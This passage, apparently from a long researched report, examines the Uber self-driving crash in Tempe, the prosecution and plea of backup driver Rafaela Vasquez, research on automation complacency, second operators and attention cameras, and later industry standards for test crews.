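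Much of the other missing evidence concerned Uber's share of the blame. Herzberg might have lived if Uber had kept the second operator, but she might also have lived if Vasquez had been watching the road. Proving that Uber's decision contributed to the death would not rule out Vasquez's inattention as a cause, though it might have made jurors less willing to indict her.

The judge refused to send the case back to the grand jury, according to ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash*. A grand jury decides only whether there is probable cause for a charge, and Arizona prosecutors have to show it evidence favorable to the defendant only if that evidence is strong enough to deter it from finding probable cause. The refusal therefore did not settle what Vasquez had been looking at.

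### Watching or listening

The lawyers' account of the phones was the most serious challenge to the prosecution and, if correct, would also change the usual story of the crash. Vasquez had two phones in the car, a work phone in a black case and a personal phone in a gold one. Hulu was installed only on the personal phone. Kratter and Morrison wrote that the interior footage shows her placing a black phone by her right knee, where she kept looking during the drive, and reaching towards the passenger seat for the gold phone after the crash.

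By this account, the driver was listening to *The Voice* over the car's Bluetooth, which Uber allowed, and glancing at Slack, the messaging app that Uber's base used to contact drivers. The lawyers said that Uber required drivers to keep up with these messages on the road and reprimanded those who answered late. *Demand For Dismissal* (Kratter and Morrison, 2022), a later letter to the county attorney, added that Uber encouraged drivers to listen to shows and podcasts to stay alert.

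The claim about the phones' colours is good because anyone with the footage could check it. The prosecutors don't seem to have tried to rebut it before trial. In a reply quoted in the letter, they called it an "alternative account" that Vasquez was free to present to a jury.

The NTSB, by contrast, concluded that her personal phone had distracted her and that she had put it at the bottom of the centre console. Her lawyers argued that the agency had relied on mistaken findings by Marsland. If they were right, the NTSB identified the wrong phone, but its timing of her glances would still stand because it came from the footage of her face.

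But the Slack account conflicts with what Vasquez told NTSB investigators in April 2018. She said then that her personal phone had been in her purse behind her and her work phone on the passenger seat, as Wired reported. She also said she had been looking at Uber's tablet. Her lawyers later said that both phones had been elsewhere and that she had been looking at one of them. The shock of the crash might explain some confusion, though the interview took place about a month afterwards.

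Her lawyers also produced no Slack messages from the minutes before the crash. They said they believed that the software the police used to copy the phones in 2018 could not detect Slack messages. Uber's records might have shown whether there were any. Slack is a poor explanation for her longest glance, which lasted 26.5 seconds, because her lawyers said Uber told drivers they could look away for up to five seconds at a time. Her last glance before the crash lasted about five seconds.

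The streaming records prove that the show was playing, and the footage proves that she was looking down, but neither proves that she was watching the show. Given the length of some glances and her changing account, it still seems more likely than not that she looked at it at least some of the time. A criminal conviction at trial would have required much stronger proof. If Uber did require drivers to read messages in a moving car, the claim that she knowingly broke its phone rule would be much weaker, and the company would bear more of the blame for her looking down.

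### Whether ordinary inattention can be criminal

The defence's second argument didn't depend on the phones. The NTSB had called Vasquez's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and Kratter and Morrison argued that typical behaviour cannot, by definition, be a gross deviation from reasonable care.

The reasonable person standard describes how people ought to behave, and much typical behaviour, such as speeding, falls below it. But the law applies the standard to a person in the same situation, and the driver had gone around the test loop 73 times. Marsland told the grand jury that he was mostly concerned with "what we expect of most people" and hadn't looked into the car's technology. The driver's lawyers had good reason to want a comparison with other people who monitor automated cars.

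That comparison might not have helped Vasquez much, because although people who monitor automation perform worse than drivers, monitoring was the only job she was trained and paid to do. The evidence in Wired is mixed. In 2013 Google let employees commute in its self-driving prototypes if they watched the road, but they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept, and Google stopped the trial within weeks. But Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had dismissed for taking a photograph during a test drive, rejected any comparison between his lapse and hers. Many of the nine operators who spoke to the magazine accepted that preventing crashes was their job.

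Visual Expert, the human-factors website that criticised the police tests, accused the NTSB of contradicting itself by emphasising how badly people supervise automation and then naming Vasquez's inattention as the cause. The two findings are consistent, because complacency can explain why she looked away, and her looking away can explain why nobody braked. Complacency may reduce her blame for the lapse, but the lapse would still be one of the causes of the crash.

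In *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal essay, Houck asked whether anyone can reasonably be expected to take over from a computer instantly. He quoted Philip Koopman's warning that telling people a car drives itself, but that they must react at once to some of its failures, is "a recipe for tragic loss events." Koopman was warning about cars sold to the public, whose owners may stop watching until the car alerts them to take over, whereas Uber had told Vasquez never to stop watching. She also didn't need to react instantly. At the NTSB's viewing distance, she had up to about 2.7 seconds to begin full braking, which is short but enough for most drivers.

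### The plea and sentence

On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, Morrison told the judge that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee and that a crash had been bound to happen. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

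Arizona law defines endangerment as recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. The offence does not require a death, so the plea avoided the argument over whether Vasquez or Uber had caused Herzberg's death. Recklessness means ignoring a known risk, which is more blameworthy than the negligence in the original charge. The plea therefore fits the claim that Vasquez knew better, even though endangerment is a less serious offence.

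The offence was an "undesignated felony", which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, due to end in July 2026. LAist described reclassification as possible, not automatic. A felony record can make it much harder to find work. She told Wired that even before her indictment, she had applied for a job at Taco Bell and was told to try again once her legal problems had settled.

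At trial, Vasquez risked years in prison, and the prosecutors risked losing before a jury that had seen the colour of the phones and heard at length about Uber. Both sides therefore had reasons to avoid a trial, which makes the plea poor evidence of what a jury would have decided.

### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez's defenders believe she became what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator, who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails despite having only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator likewise protects the reputation of the system and of the organisation that built it. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who had to respond to failures while their instruments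 gave them confusing information.

Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy at University College London, reported in an essay that an Uber engineer had accused the company of blaming a homeless woman and a Latina driver with a criminal record "even though we all knew Perception was broken". Perception was the software that interpreted sensor data. Kratter and Morrison quoted the essay in their motion. Stilgoe thought the software failed to recognise Herzberg partly because of a choice about how safe the technology had to be before Uber tested it on the road.

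Uber relied heavily on its drivers but didn't tell them everything, such as when the software's one-second delay had begun. Vasquez's lawyers also said she didn't know that Volvo's braking was off. They wrote that drivers had once switched it off by hand before leaving the garage, but that after a series of minor accidents there, Uber told them it was always on. If so, Uber had wrongly told Vasquez that the car had a backup other than her.

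Her case differs importantly from Elish's examples because she was looking away from the road. The operators at Three Mile Island were looking at their instruments but misunderstood them. Vasquez had a clear windscreen, a working brake pedal and enough time to react. The hidden flaws in Uber's software explain why the car needed her, but they didn't stop her from seeing the road.

A defender of Elish's idea could answer that people also have limited control over their attention, especially after months of uneventful laps, and that Uber had created those conditions. That reply is fair if the driver's mind had wandered, but much weaker if she chose to watch a talent show. How well the idea fits therefore depends largely on the unresolved question of what she was looking at on her phones. If she was reading messages that Uber required her to read, she is close to a perfect example, because the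 company would have caused the distraction that led to her conviction. If she was watching *The Voice*, she bore real blame herself, and the remaining complaint is that others who were also to blame were not held responsible.

That second complaint is still persuasive. The NTSB spread responsibility widely, and Uber lost its Arizona test programme and paid Herzberg's family. But none of the managers who removed the second operator or neglected the footage was charged. Wired reported that some employees were surprised that no leader had even lost their job over the crash.

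### Why the outcomes don't contradict each other

The NTSB investigates crashes to prevent future ones, and it can identify causes without deciding whether any of them was a crime. Federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Vasquez's plea established only that she admitted endangerment, and no court ruled on what she was looking at or whether Uber had been negligent. Uber paid to settle the family's claims privately, which a company may do whether or not it thinks it would lose.

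People on both sides of the dispute have read too much into the NTSB's findings. Some cite its statement of probable cause as proof of guilt, but the agency does not investigate to determine guilt. Vasquez's lawyers wrote that her conduct "barely cracked" the agency's top ten concerns because her inattention first appears in finding 9, but the findings are not in order of blame. The first is a list of things that played no part in the crash, and the second is that the emergency services responded well.

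### Whether prosecution strengthens oversight

The best argument for prosecuting Vasquez is deterrence. A backup driver who knows a court may hold her responsible has good reason to leave her own phone at the garage. Prosecutors have taken the same approach to private motorists. LAist reported that California charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022 after his car ran a red light on Autopilot and killed two people.

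But deterrence works only on choices, and much of automation complacency isn't chosen. Uber's drivers also already had a lot to lose, since they earned about $20 to $24 an hour with full benefits, a middle-class wage in the area, and the company could fire them for touching a phone. It still caught 18 of them doing so. The rule was weak because drivers had little chance of being caught, and a charge brought more than two years after a crash does little to raise that chance.

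Prosecution may also make drivers less candid. After an officer had read Vasquez her rights, she kept talking to the police, and her later interview with the NTSB gave her critics an account to use against her. A backup driver who followed her case would be sensible to say nothing until a lawyer arrived, and one who had come close to a crash might prefer not to report it. This is a guess about how drivers would respond, but the reporting systems Uber set up after the crash depend on employees admitting mistakes.

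The effect on companies is probably smaller still. In the month after Polk cleared Uber, SoftBank, Denso and Toyota invested $1 billion in its self-driving division at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Charging the company, or a manager who approved the single-driver policy, would have put pressure on the people who decide how many drivers ride in a car and who supervises them. It might also have made Uber less open with the NTSB, where an investigator praised the company's cooperation. Charging only Vasquez did not put that pressure on anyone at Uber. The company had already brought back the second operator and installed the attention cameras by December 2018, 20 months before the grand jury indicted her.

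## Whether a second person or an attention camera keeps a driver watching

Uber ATG introduced the second operator and the attention camera together, in the same two cars, and published no results for either. The evidence on whether they keep a driver watching therefore comes mostly from studies of other people, such as students using flight simulators, volunteers on test tracks and owners of partly automated cars.

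To prevent a crash like the one in Tempe, a backup driver has to look at the road, understand that the car won't deal with what is ahead, and brake or steer in time. An attention camera measures only whether the driver is looking. Many experiments also measure just one of these steps, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

### Why reliable automation is hard to monitor

The NTSB's account of automation complacency draws partly on *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two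 levels every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were much worse than the others at catching its failures.

The 1993 study counted automation as constant even when it was constantly poor, so its result suggests that predictability matters as well as quality. Someone with several things to do will probably stop checking the one that never changes. People often summarise this research slightly differently, as showing that better automation makes people worse at monitoring it, and the NTSB cited an earlier study for that claim.

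In the same experiment, participants whose only task was monitoring caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. That supports Uber's decision to take event logging away from the driver. But a bored participant in a half-hour laboratory session has little else to look at. The driver in Tempe also had little to do except monitor the car, but she had a phone within sight.

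In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watch a map and respond to gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced 94 of the 100 events. Those students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid.

The aid still improved the students' overall scores, from about 84 correct responses to 89. It helped on most events, but on the few it failed to announce, students did much worse than they did without it, which would be a serious problem if one of those events were a pedestrian. The students knew the aid was imperfect and thought it less reliable than it was, so blind trust doesn't explain the misses. Those who felt the aid relieved them of responsibility tended to miss more.

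Failures in these experiments were far more frequent than a backup driver would expect on a familiar route. The aid in Skitka's experiment missed an event about once every 11 minutes, whereas the driver in Tempe had completed the loop 73 times. If rare failures are harder to catch, the laboratory figures may understate the problem on the road. However, a person responsible for a moving car has a much stronger reason to pay attention than a student whose missed gauge reading hurts nobody.

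### Whether two people catch more than one

A second person in the car seems likely to help, since either person might notice what the other misses. Skitka tested this on the same simulator with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the screen but also worked through two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

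The aid again failed to announce six events. Participants missed 1.85 of them on average, and pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone. Having a partner also did not make people less likely to follow the aid when it gave bad advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published these results in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology* in 2000.

The second person may still have helped, even though the experiment found no significant difference. By a rough calculation from the spread of the scores, an experiment of this size had less than an even chance of detecting a partner who cut missed events by a third. But if two people had watched independently, and each had missed about 31 percent of the unannounced events, a pair would have missed only about 10 percent. The experiment would very probably have detected a difference that big, so the pairs were not working as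 two independent lookouts.

Skitka discussed research that could explain why. People often make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. In a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people who watched a screen for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. Other research has found that the presence of other people improves performance by strengthening whatever a person is already inclined to do. That would help a driver who is inclined to watch the road, but two bored people might encourage each other to chat.

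Like the second person in the experiment, who had multiplication problems to solve, Uber's co-pilot had another job, making notes on the system's behaviour. The multiplication problems are the most obvious reason to think the experiment was unfair to the second person, but they resemble the note-taking that most weakens Uber's co-pilots as lookouts. A company that wanted a real second lookout would give that person as little else to do as possible, for example by leaving most notes until the car had stopped.

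Training didn't solve the problem either. Students who learned about the two types of error followed bad advice less often, on average 2.59 times out of six compared with 3.84 under the usual instructions, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce. Those missed events are closer to what happened in Tempe, where the car's warning came too late to help. Uber's longer lessons on distraction and the limits of its software may have had other benefits, but this result suggests they may not have made drivers more vigilant.

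None of this tests whether a second person would stop a driver from watching television. Skitka measured whether pairs of students noticed events on a screen, and the students had no show to watch. The experiment is evidence that a second operator adds little as a lookout, but it provides almost no evidence about whether one would help by reminding the driver of their duties, which would probably have mattered more in Tempe.

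There is little direct evidence on whether having company reminds a driver to keep watching. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) studied 40 people riding on a test track in a car with a conversational agent, based on a large language model, that checked in with them and drew their attention to their surroundings. The study used video, sleepiness ratings and interviews, and participants found the agent helpful for staying vigilant. Conversation may therefore plausibly counter the drowsiness of having nothing to do. But the participants' view that the agent helped doesn't show that they would brake sooner, and the study concerned cars that let the person stop monitoring until the system asks them to take over. The companion was also a machine, so if the idea works, a company could use it to argue against putting a second person in the car.

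### What drivers learn from reminders

The best field evidence on attention alerts comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, averaging about 650 miles with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires constant supervision. If it detected too little turning force on the wheel, it showed a silent message, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

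| Week | First-stage alerts only | Alerts that escalated | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 793 | 38 | 9 |
| 2 | 866 | 17 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,023 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 1,104 | 9 | 1 |

Drivers learned to respond before the alerts became unpleasant, but they also triggered more alerts. After allowing for mileage, Mueller and colleagues estimated that first-stage alerts were 26 percent more frequent in the fourth week than in the first, while escalated alerts were 64 percent less frequent. Around the first-stage alerts, the share of time drivers spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 percentage points. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended.

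It is unclear whether this made them safer overall. Long lapses are more dangerous than short ones, so having many short lapses instead of a few long ones could reduce the risk. But the researchers examined behaviour only around the alerts, so they couldn't tell how much of each trip drivers spent distracted. The study also had no group without alerts, and drivers might have become even less attentive without them. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, in which people were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start.

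Some of the Tesla results reflect its crude monitoring. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use them to check attention. In about half of the first-stage alerts with clear footage, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it hard enough. Other drivers triggered the steering sensor with a knee. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that people can learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

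A camera like Uber's is harder to fool than a steering-wheel sensor, which a driver can satisfy with a knee, and it comes closer to measuring whether the driver is watching the road. Its chime is also better than a silent message, because a sound can prompt a driver to look up without giving them anything to read. During Tesla's silent first-stage alerts, the share of time that drivers looked at the road fell from 77 to 56 percent, largely because they looked at the display instead.

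But drivers could still learn how long they can look away before a camera with a fixed threshold reacts. If the chime sounds after four seconds, a backup driver can read a phone for three, glance up and go back to reading without triggering a report to the supervisor. Mueller and colleagues suggested that systems might adapt to repeated lapses within a trip. Uber could have done something similar by measuring the total time a driver spent looking down in each minute.

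The consequences of ignoring an alert matter too. Lockouts became rarer during the month, which suggests that drivers wanted to avoid them, although one person accounted for 12 of the 16. The nearest equivalent at Uber is losing the job, which is a much bigger penalty but comes later.

Drivers may accept cameras more readily than Brad Templeton feared when he warned that Uber's employees might look for ways around them. In IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025), nearly nine in ten owners with a camera that detects distraction and drowsiness said they used it most or all of the time. Most also believed it made them safer. However, these owners could switch the camera off, and its alerts didn't go to their employer. Their approval also doesn't show that the camera prevented any crashes.

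### Drivers who looked and still crashed

Even a perfect camera would not solve a problem that Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) described in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. The researchers, who worked for Volvo Cars, ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automated car would hit unless the driver intervened.

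Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers, or 28 percent, crashed while looking at the object, even though the researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities. The researchers concluded that these drivers had seen the object but had not understood that they needed to act, presumably because they expected the car to deal with it.

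The 28 percent figure needs some caution because it combines results for a car, which anyone would want to avoid, and a bag, which some people might think harmless. The object also appeared suddenly from behind another vehicle, so the test was probably harder than Tempe, where a driver could have seen Herzberg for nearly four seconds. The figure also doesn't show how much automation contributed, since people in ordinary cars hit suddenly revealed objects too.

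A 2026 simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared ordinary driving with supervising a car that steered and controlled its own speed, in daylight and after dark. In the three events where a hazard developed, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later under automation, with less time left before a collision. The researchers found little sign that the drivers had been slower to look. The only significant result on that measure involved a pedestrian who did not become a hazard, and the researchers suspected it was due to chance.

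Both studies suggest that people can keep their eyes on a hazard while waiting for the car to respond. If an alert had made the driver in Tempe look up four seconds before impact, she would still have had to decide that the car wasn't going to brake for Herzberg, and her earlier laps had given her little reason to think it wouldn't.

Attention alerts can still help, since most of the drivers in Victor's study avoided the object and someone looking at a phone has almost no chance of doing so. But the share of time that drivers spend looking at the road doesn't measure how well they can prevent a crash.

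### What a camera measures and what a companion can improve

The table separates the three steps and compares Uber's camera with its co-pilot.

| What the driver must do | What the camera measures | How a co-pilot could help |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the road | Whether the driver looks away for several seconds | Object to a phone, or make the driver embarrassed to use one |
| Understand the hazard | Nothing | Name the hazard and say that the car isn't responding |
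| Brake or steer in time | Nothing | Call out sooner; Uber's co-pilot apparently had no brake pedal |

The camera is clearly better at catching long glances away from the road, because a co-pilot can get bored, become friends with the driver or miss a glance while typing. But a co-pilot can recognise problems that the camera can't, such as a driver who is facing the road but falling asleep or listening intently to a show. Mueller and colleagues noted that no system on the market could determine what a driver was thinking, and although a co-pilot can't do so either, they can ask the driver.

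In principle, a companion could help most in the situation in the second row. "She's crossing and it isn't slowing" tells a driver far more than a chime does. Uber's co-pilots were also supposed to monitor the self-driving system, so they might have been able to see that the software had misidentified someone. That is an inference from their job description, and Skitka's findings on pairs are a reason not to rely on it. Co-pilots can pass on only what they have noticed and understood, and they may be waiting for the computer to respond, just as the driver is.

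Conversation can also distract drivers from the road. Mueller and colleagues classed talking to a passenger as unrelated to driving, and some of their drivers looked over their shoulders while talking. How much Uber's communication training helps therefore depends on whether the two specialists mostly talk about the road.

Neither measure does much once the driver has understood the danger (the third row). In the Tesla study, drivers with their hands off the wheel took an average of 2.6 seconds to put one back after an alert began. The alerts were routine reminders, often silent at first, so drivers would probably respond faster to a sudden danger. Still, 2.6 seconds is long compared with the 2 to 4 seconds available in Tempe.

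### How far the results apply to paid test crews

Backup drivers should be better monitors than students or car owners. They are paid to do the job, their employer tells them to expect mistakes, and they can be fired for using a phone. They also see the software fail more often than the owner of a finished car would, which may keep them from expecting it to handle everything. Frequent failures don't guarantee attention, though, since people in Parasuraman's study also became less attentive when the routine was constantly poor.

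Other differences should make paid drivers less attentive than private owners. Paid drivers spend hours on routes that they didn't choose and may repeat hundreds of times, whereas a private owner on a motorway is trying to get somewhere. Mueller and colleagues noted that people sometimes multitask to stay mentally alert when driving gives them too little to do.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also found that automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of one's own checks, affects teams as well as individuals. Skitka mentioned a related NASA simulation in which two-person crews of pilots also showed the bias, but the simulation did not include pilots working alone for comparison.

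Test crews probably make the same kinds of error as the students, but the percentages don't apply to them. The student results don't mean that 28 percent of Uber's specialists would have hit an object in front of them, or that a second specialist would have made no difference just because a second student didn't.

Waymo, which has more experience with paid test drivers than most companies, seems to have reached a similar view. After volunteers stopped watching the road in Google's early prototypes, the company decided the safest solution was a car that needed no human intervention, according to Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022). In the meantime it kept using trained backup drivers and published its methods for keeping them alert in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022).

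CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022) listed five parts of Waymo's programme: continued education, awareness and reporting, real-time assessment of vigilance, supplemental engagement, and adaptive scheduling. The list suggests Waymo didn't think an alert was enough by itself. But the framework is about fatigue, which was not a factor in Tempe, and it describes a careful company's practices without testing whether they work.

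### What data would settle the question

No one appears to have published a comparison of one-person and two-person test crews on public roads, or of professional test drivers with and without an attention camera. Uber's tests after December 2018 couldn't have provided either comparison, because every car had a second person and an attention camera.

Uber's older footage might have shown whether a second operator kept drivers watching the road. The 18 drivers Uber caught aren't enough to compare phone violations before and after it went from two operators to one, because its checks usually followed complaints. Someone would need to review a random sample of drives from each period and record how often drivers looked away, for how long and at what.

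A company could compare these measures more reliably by randomly assigning drivers to work alone, alone with an attention alert, with a co-pilot, or with both. A camera would record every driver but sound an alert only in the groups assigned one. Long glances away from the road are far more common than crashes, so a company with a moderately large fleet could probably detect a difference within weeks. The trial would have to run for at least a few months to show whether drivers learned how long they could look away without triggering the alert, or whether co-pilots became complacent too. After Tempe, it would be hard to justify leaving some drivers alone without an alert on public roads, so that part of the trial would belong on a closed track.

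Researchers could also use the track to test whether crews understand a hazard and act on it. They could have working test crews supervise a car for a full, uneventful shift and, near the end, stage a hazard that the car ignores. They would measure when each person first looked at the hazard, when the co-pilot called out and when the driver braked. The hazard would need to come late because a crew that expects a surprise will perform much better than one that has stopped expecting anything.

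Existing records of when drivers take over are a limited measure of whether they keep watching. *A temporal analysis of safety drivers taking back control* (2019) used takeover and mileage data that Waymo had released for 2018, partly because earlier research suggested that vigilance declines over time. But such data doesn't show how often a driver should have taken over and didn't, so a falling number of takeovers could mean better software or less alert drivers. To tell which, a company would have to replay the sensor data, find the moments when the driver should have intervened, and check what the driver was doing.

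Reviewers would also find some footage unusable. Mueller and colleagues had no usable data on where drivers were looking in about a third of the first-stage alerts, because of darkness, sunglasses and other obstacles. Herzberg died at night, so a study that counted only clear daytime footage would leave out the conditions that most need checking.

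## Whether test vehicles kept their human backups

Uber ATG put two people in every car when it resumed testing in December 2018. Two years later, Uber agreed to sell the division, which had not yet run a car with nobody inside. Uber's testing therefore doesn't show whether the second operator was a permanent measure or a step toward removing everyone from the car. Later practice suggests it was a step toward removing everyone. The industry's guidance associates the second person with early testing, and several companies have since run vehicles with nobody inside, although two of them later put people back in some form.

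### Uber sells its self-driving division

In December 2020 Uber announced that it would sell Uber ATG to Aurora, a self-driving company founded in 2017, and the sale closed in January 2021. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber sells its self-driving vehicles arm* (2020), SoftBank, Benchmark and other investors had spent months privately urging Dara Khosrowshahi to reconsider the project because of its high cost and long time frame. Uber was also cutting other expensive ventures, hoping to turn a profit in 2021.

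Uber invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal and received a 26 percent stake (Carey, 2020, *Uber ditches AV division in deal with Aurora Technologies*). The stake was worth about $2.6 billion at the $10 billion valuation Aurora expected. Investors had valued Uber ATG at $7.25 billion in 2019, so Uber was paying to leave a business that had lost much of its value. The purchase increased Aurora's workforce from 600 to more than 1,600, according to WPXI's *Aurora closes acquisition of Uber ATG, forms partnership with PACCAR*, and much of what Uber ATG had learned about running test crews presumably went with its staff.

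Uber now sells rides in other companies' self-driving cars. In April, S&P Global (2026) listed Waymo's cars in Atlanta, Austin and Phoenix, Avride's in Dallas, Motional's in Las Vegas and WeRide's in three Gulf cities. It said the arrangement lets Uber pass the substantial costs and risks of development to its partners. By May, Uber had more than two dozen such partnerships, according to Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026). Uber calls this a hybrid network of robotaxis and human drivers, but the drivers work in their own cars and don't supervise the robotaxis.

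### What Uber asks of its partners

Uber has published safety guidelines for these partners since 2022. In the current edition, Uber (2025) discusses the topics that a partner's safety plan might cover, from cybersecurity to food hygiene in delivery robots. When Uber (2026) presented the edition on its website in April, it wrote that it assesses each plan individually and does not hold every partner to a single standard or metric.

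For cars with a backup driver, Uber lists measures that developers have used before. They include a system that records prolonged inattention and alerts the driver in real time, a ban on hand-held devices, scheduled breaks, and controls that let the driver take over the steering and brakes at any moment. Most of this resembles what Uber ATG did after the crash, with the notable exception of the second operator. Uber mentions a co-driver as a role in which trainees can learn, but it gives no crew size for any stage of testing, so a partner could use one driver and an attention camera and still follow the list.

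Uber also treats the backup driver as temporary. It recommends that a developer test with a safety driver, then run the complete driverless system in a controlled setting, and only then launch without a driver, meeting set criteria before each step. May Mobility, one of Uber's partners, similarly planned to start with safety operators in its cars in Arlington, Texas, and go driverless later, according to the City of Arlington's *Uber, May Mobility Team Up to Launch Autonomous Vehicles in Arlington*.

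The guidelines' section on a partner's organisation follows the four parts of the safety management system that the NTSB told Uber ATG to complete. Uber was building that system for its own tests, and now it asks other companies about theirs.

Uber judges whether a partner's submission is credible but does not verify the evidence behind it, and it leaves the partner to decide whether a car is safe enough for public roads. It does visit partners for a demonstration, hold review meetings and collect monthly figures on collisions, traffic citations and complaints. The figures it names do not include lapses by backup drivers, which Philip Koopman had wanted companies to publish.

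### What became standard for test crews

The most detailed public guidance on crews comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group run by an affiliate of SAE International, an engineering standards body. Uber ATG joined the group in August 2019, according to Automotive Testing Technology International's *Uber ATG joins SAE's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium* (2019). Three months later, the group published *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection* (2019), using the industry's term for a backup driver. Companies don't have to follow the guidance.

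The table compares it with Uber's current guidelines.

| Topic | Consortium's practice (2019) | Uber's partner guidelines (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | At least two during early-stage testing | No number |
| Attention monitoring | Monitor and record the driver, with live warnings or periodic reviews of trip data | Detect and record prolonged inattention, with live alerts |
| Breaks | 15 minutes every two hours, as a baseline | Mandatory breaks, with no interval |
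| Personal devices | None for the driver, and none for the co-driver while the computer drives | No hand-held devices for the driver |
| Status | Voluntary | Examples for a partner to consider |

The consortium wanted a second person to take notes and watch the systems so that the driver could concentrate on safety. It recommended a clear division of labour but wanted either person to feel free to raise a concern. It also advised crews to talk only about the safe operation of the car, to reduce the distraction a companion can cause.

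The two-person recommendation covers only "early-stage" testing, which the consortium defined as demonstrating a prototype in the environment where it will operate. Uber's car in Tempe would almost certainly have qualified. But the consortium set no mileage or failure rate at which this stage ends, so each company can decide when its software is good enough to test without the second person.

The consortium recognised that drivers have to stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer, and warned that "repeated success during test does not reduce the need for oversight vigilance." Yet its guidance starts with a second person and a camera, and in effect lets a company keep only the camera once the software has improved, which is when the remaining driver is most likely to become complacent. The consortium's answer was that driver monitoring may become more important as the technology matures.

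The monitoring advice is also fairly loose, because a company whose system gives no live warnings can review its trip data periodically instead. Uber ATG had nominally done the same before the crash, so the advice's effect would depend on how often a company did the reviews.

Gardner Business Media's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers* reported that the 2019 revision of J3018, SAE's document on road testing, recommended two people in each test vehicle, partly to keep each other attentive. It noted that the original 2015 version had largely left out backup drivers, who came under greater scrutiny after the Uber crash. This reasonably links Tempe to the new attention to drivers, but it doesn't show that the crash caused any particular rule, and most developers already used two people.

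In December 2020, SAE International (2020) updated J3018 to include content from the consortium's practice. It also reclassified the document from an information report to a recommended practice, which gives it more standing but doesn't make it law. Uber's 2025 guidelines still refer partners to this edition.

SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) covers only backup drivers inside the vehicle because, according to its scope, too little was known about supervising a test car remotely to offer even preliminary advice. It also does not address how companies should collect and keep data on their drivers' performance.

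*SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), a post on Koopman's blog Safe Autonomy, made a related criticism. It recommended J3018 as a minimum for anyone testing on public roads, and cited Tempe as proof that a safety driver alone does not make a test safe. But it found the document "a bit light" on measuring whether the driver actually reduces risk, since the document seemed to assume that training would be enough. This gap is serious because Uber's driver in Tempe had completed her training.

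SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (July 2026) added a way to certify individual drivers. An approved examiner tests the driver's skills, and employers can use the result when hiring. The certificate should help screen out people who can't handle a car in an emergency, but it is much less likely to predict who will still be watching the road after dozens of laps of the same route.

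### Aurora and Cruise

Aurora, which had bought Uber's test programme, later developed self-driving trucks. In spring 2025 it began hauling freight in Texas with nobody in the driver's seat, but within weeks it put an observer in that seat. Aurora said that PACCAR, which made the trucks, had asked for the observer because some parts were still prototypes. Aurora maintained that its system did not need the observer, who was not there to drive.

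The request shows that a supplier can get a person put back in the cab without an order from a regulator. But a person with no driving duties is a weaker safeguard than a backup driver, even if the two look similar from outside. Aurora continued to find customers, and in December 2025 it announced that Detmar had chosen it to supply an expanded fleet of autonomous trucks.

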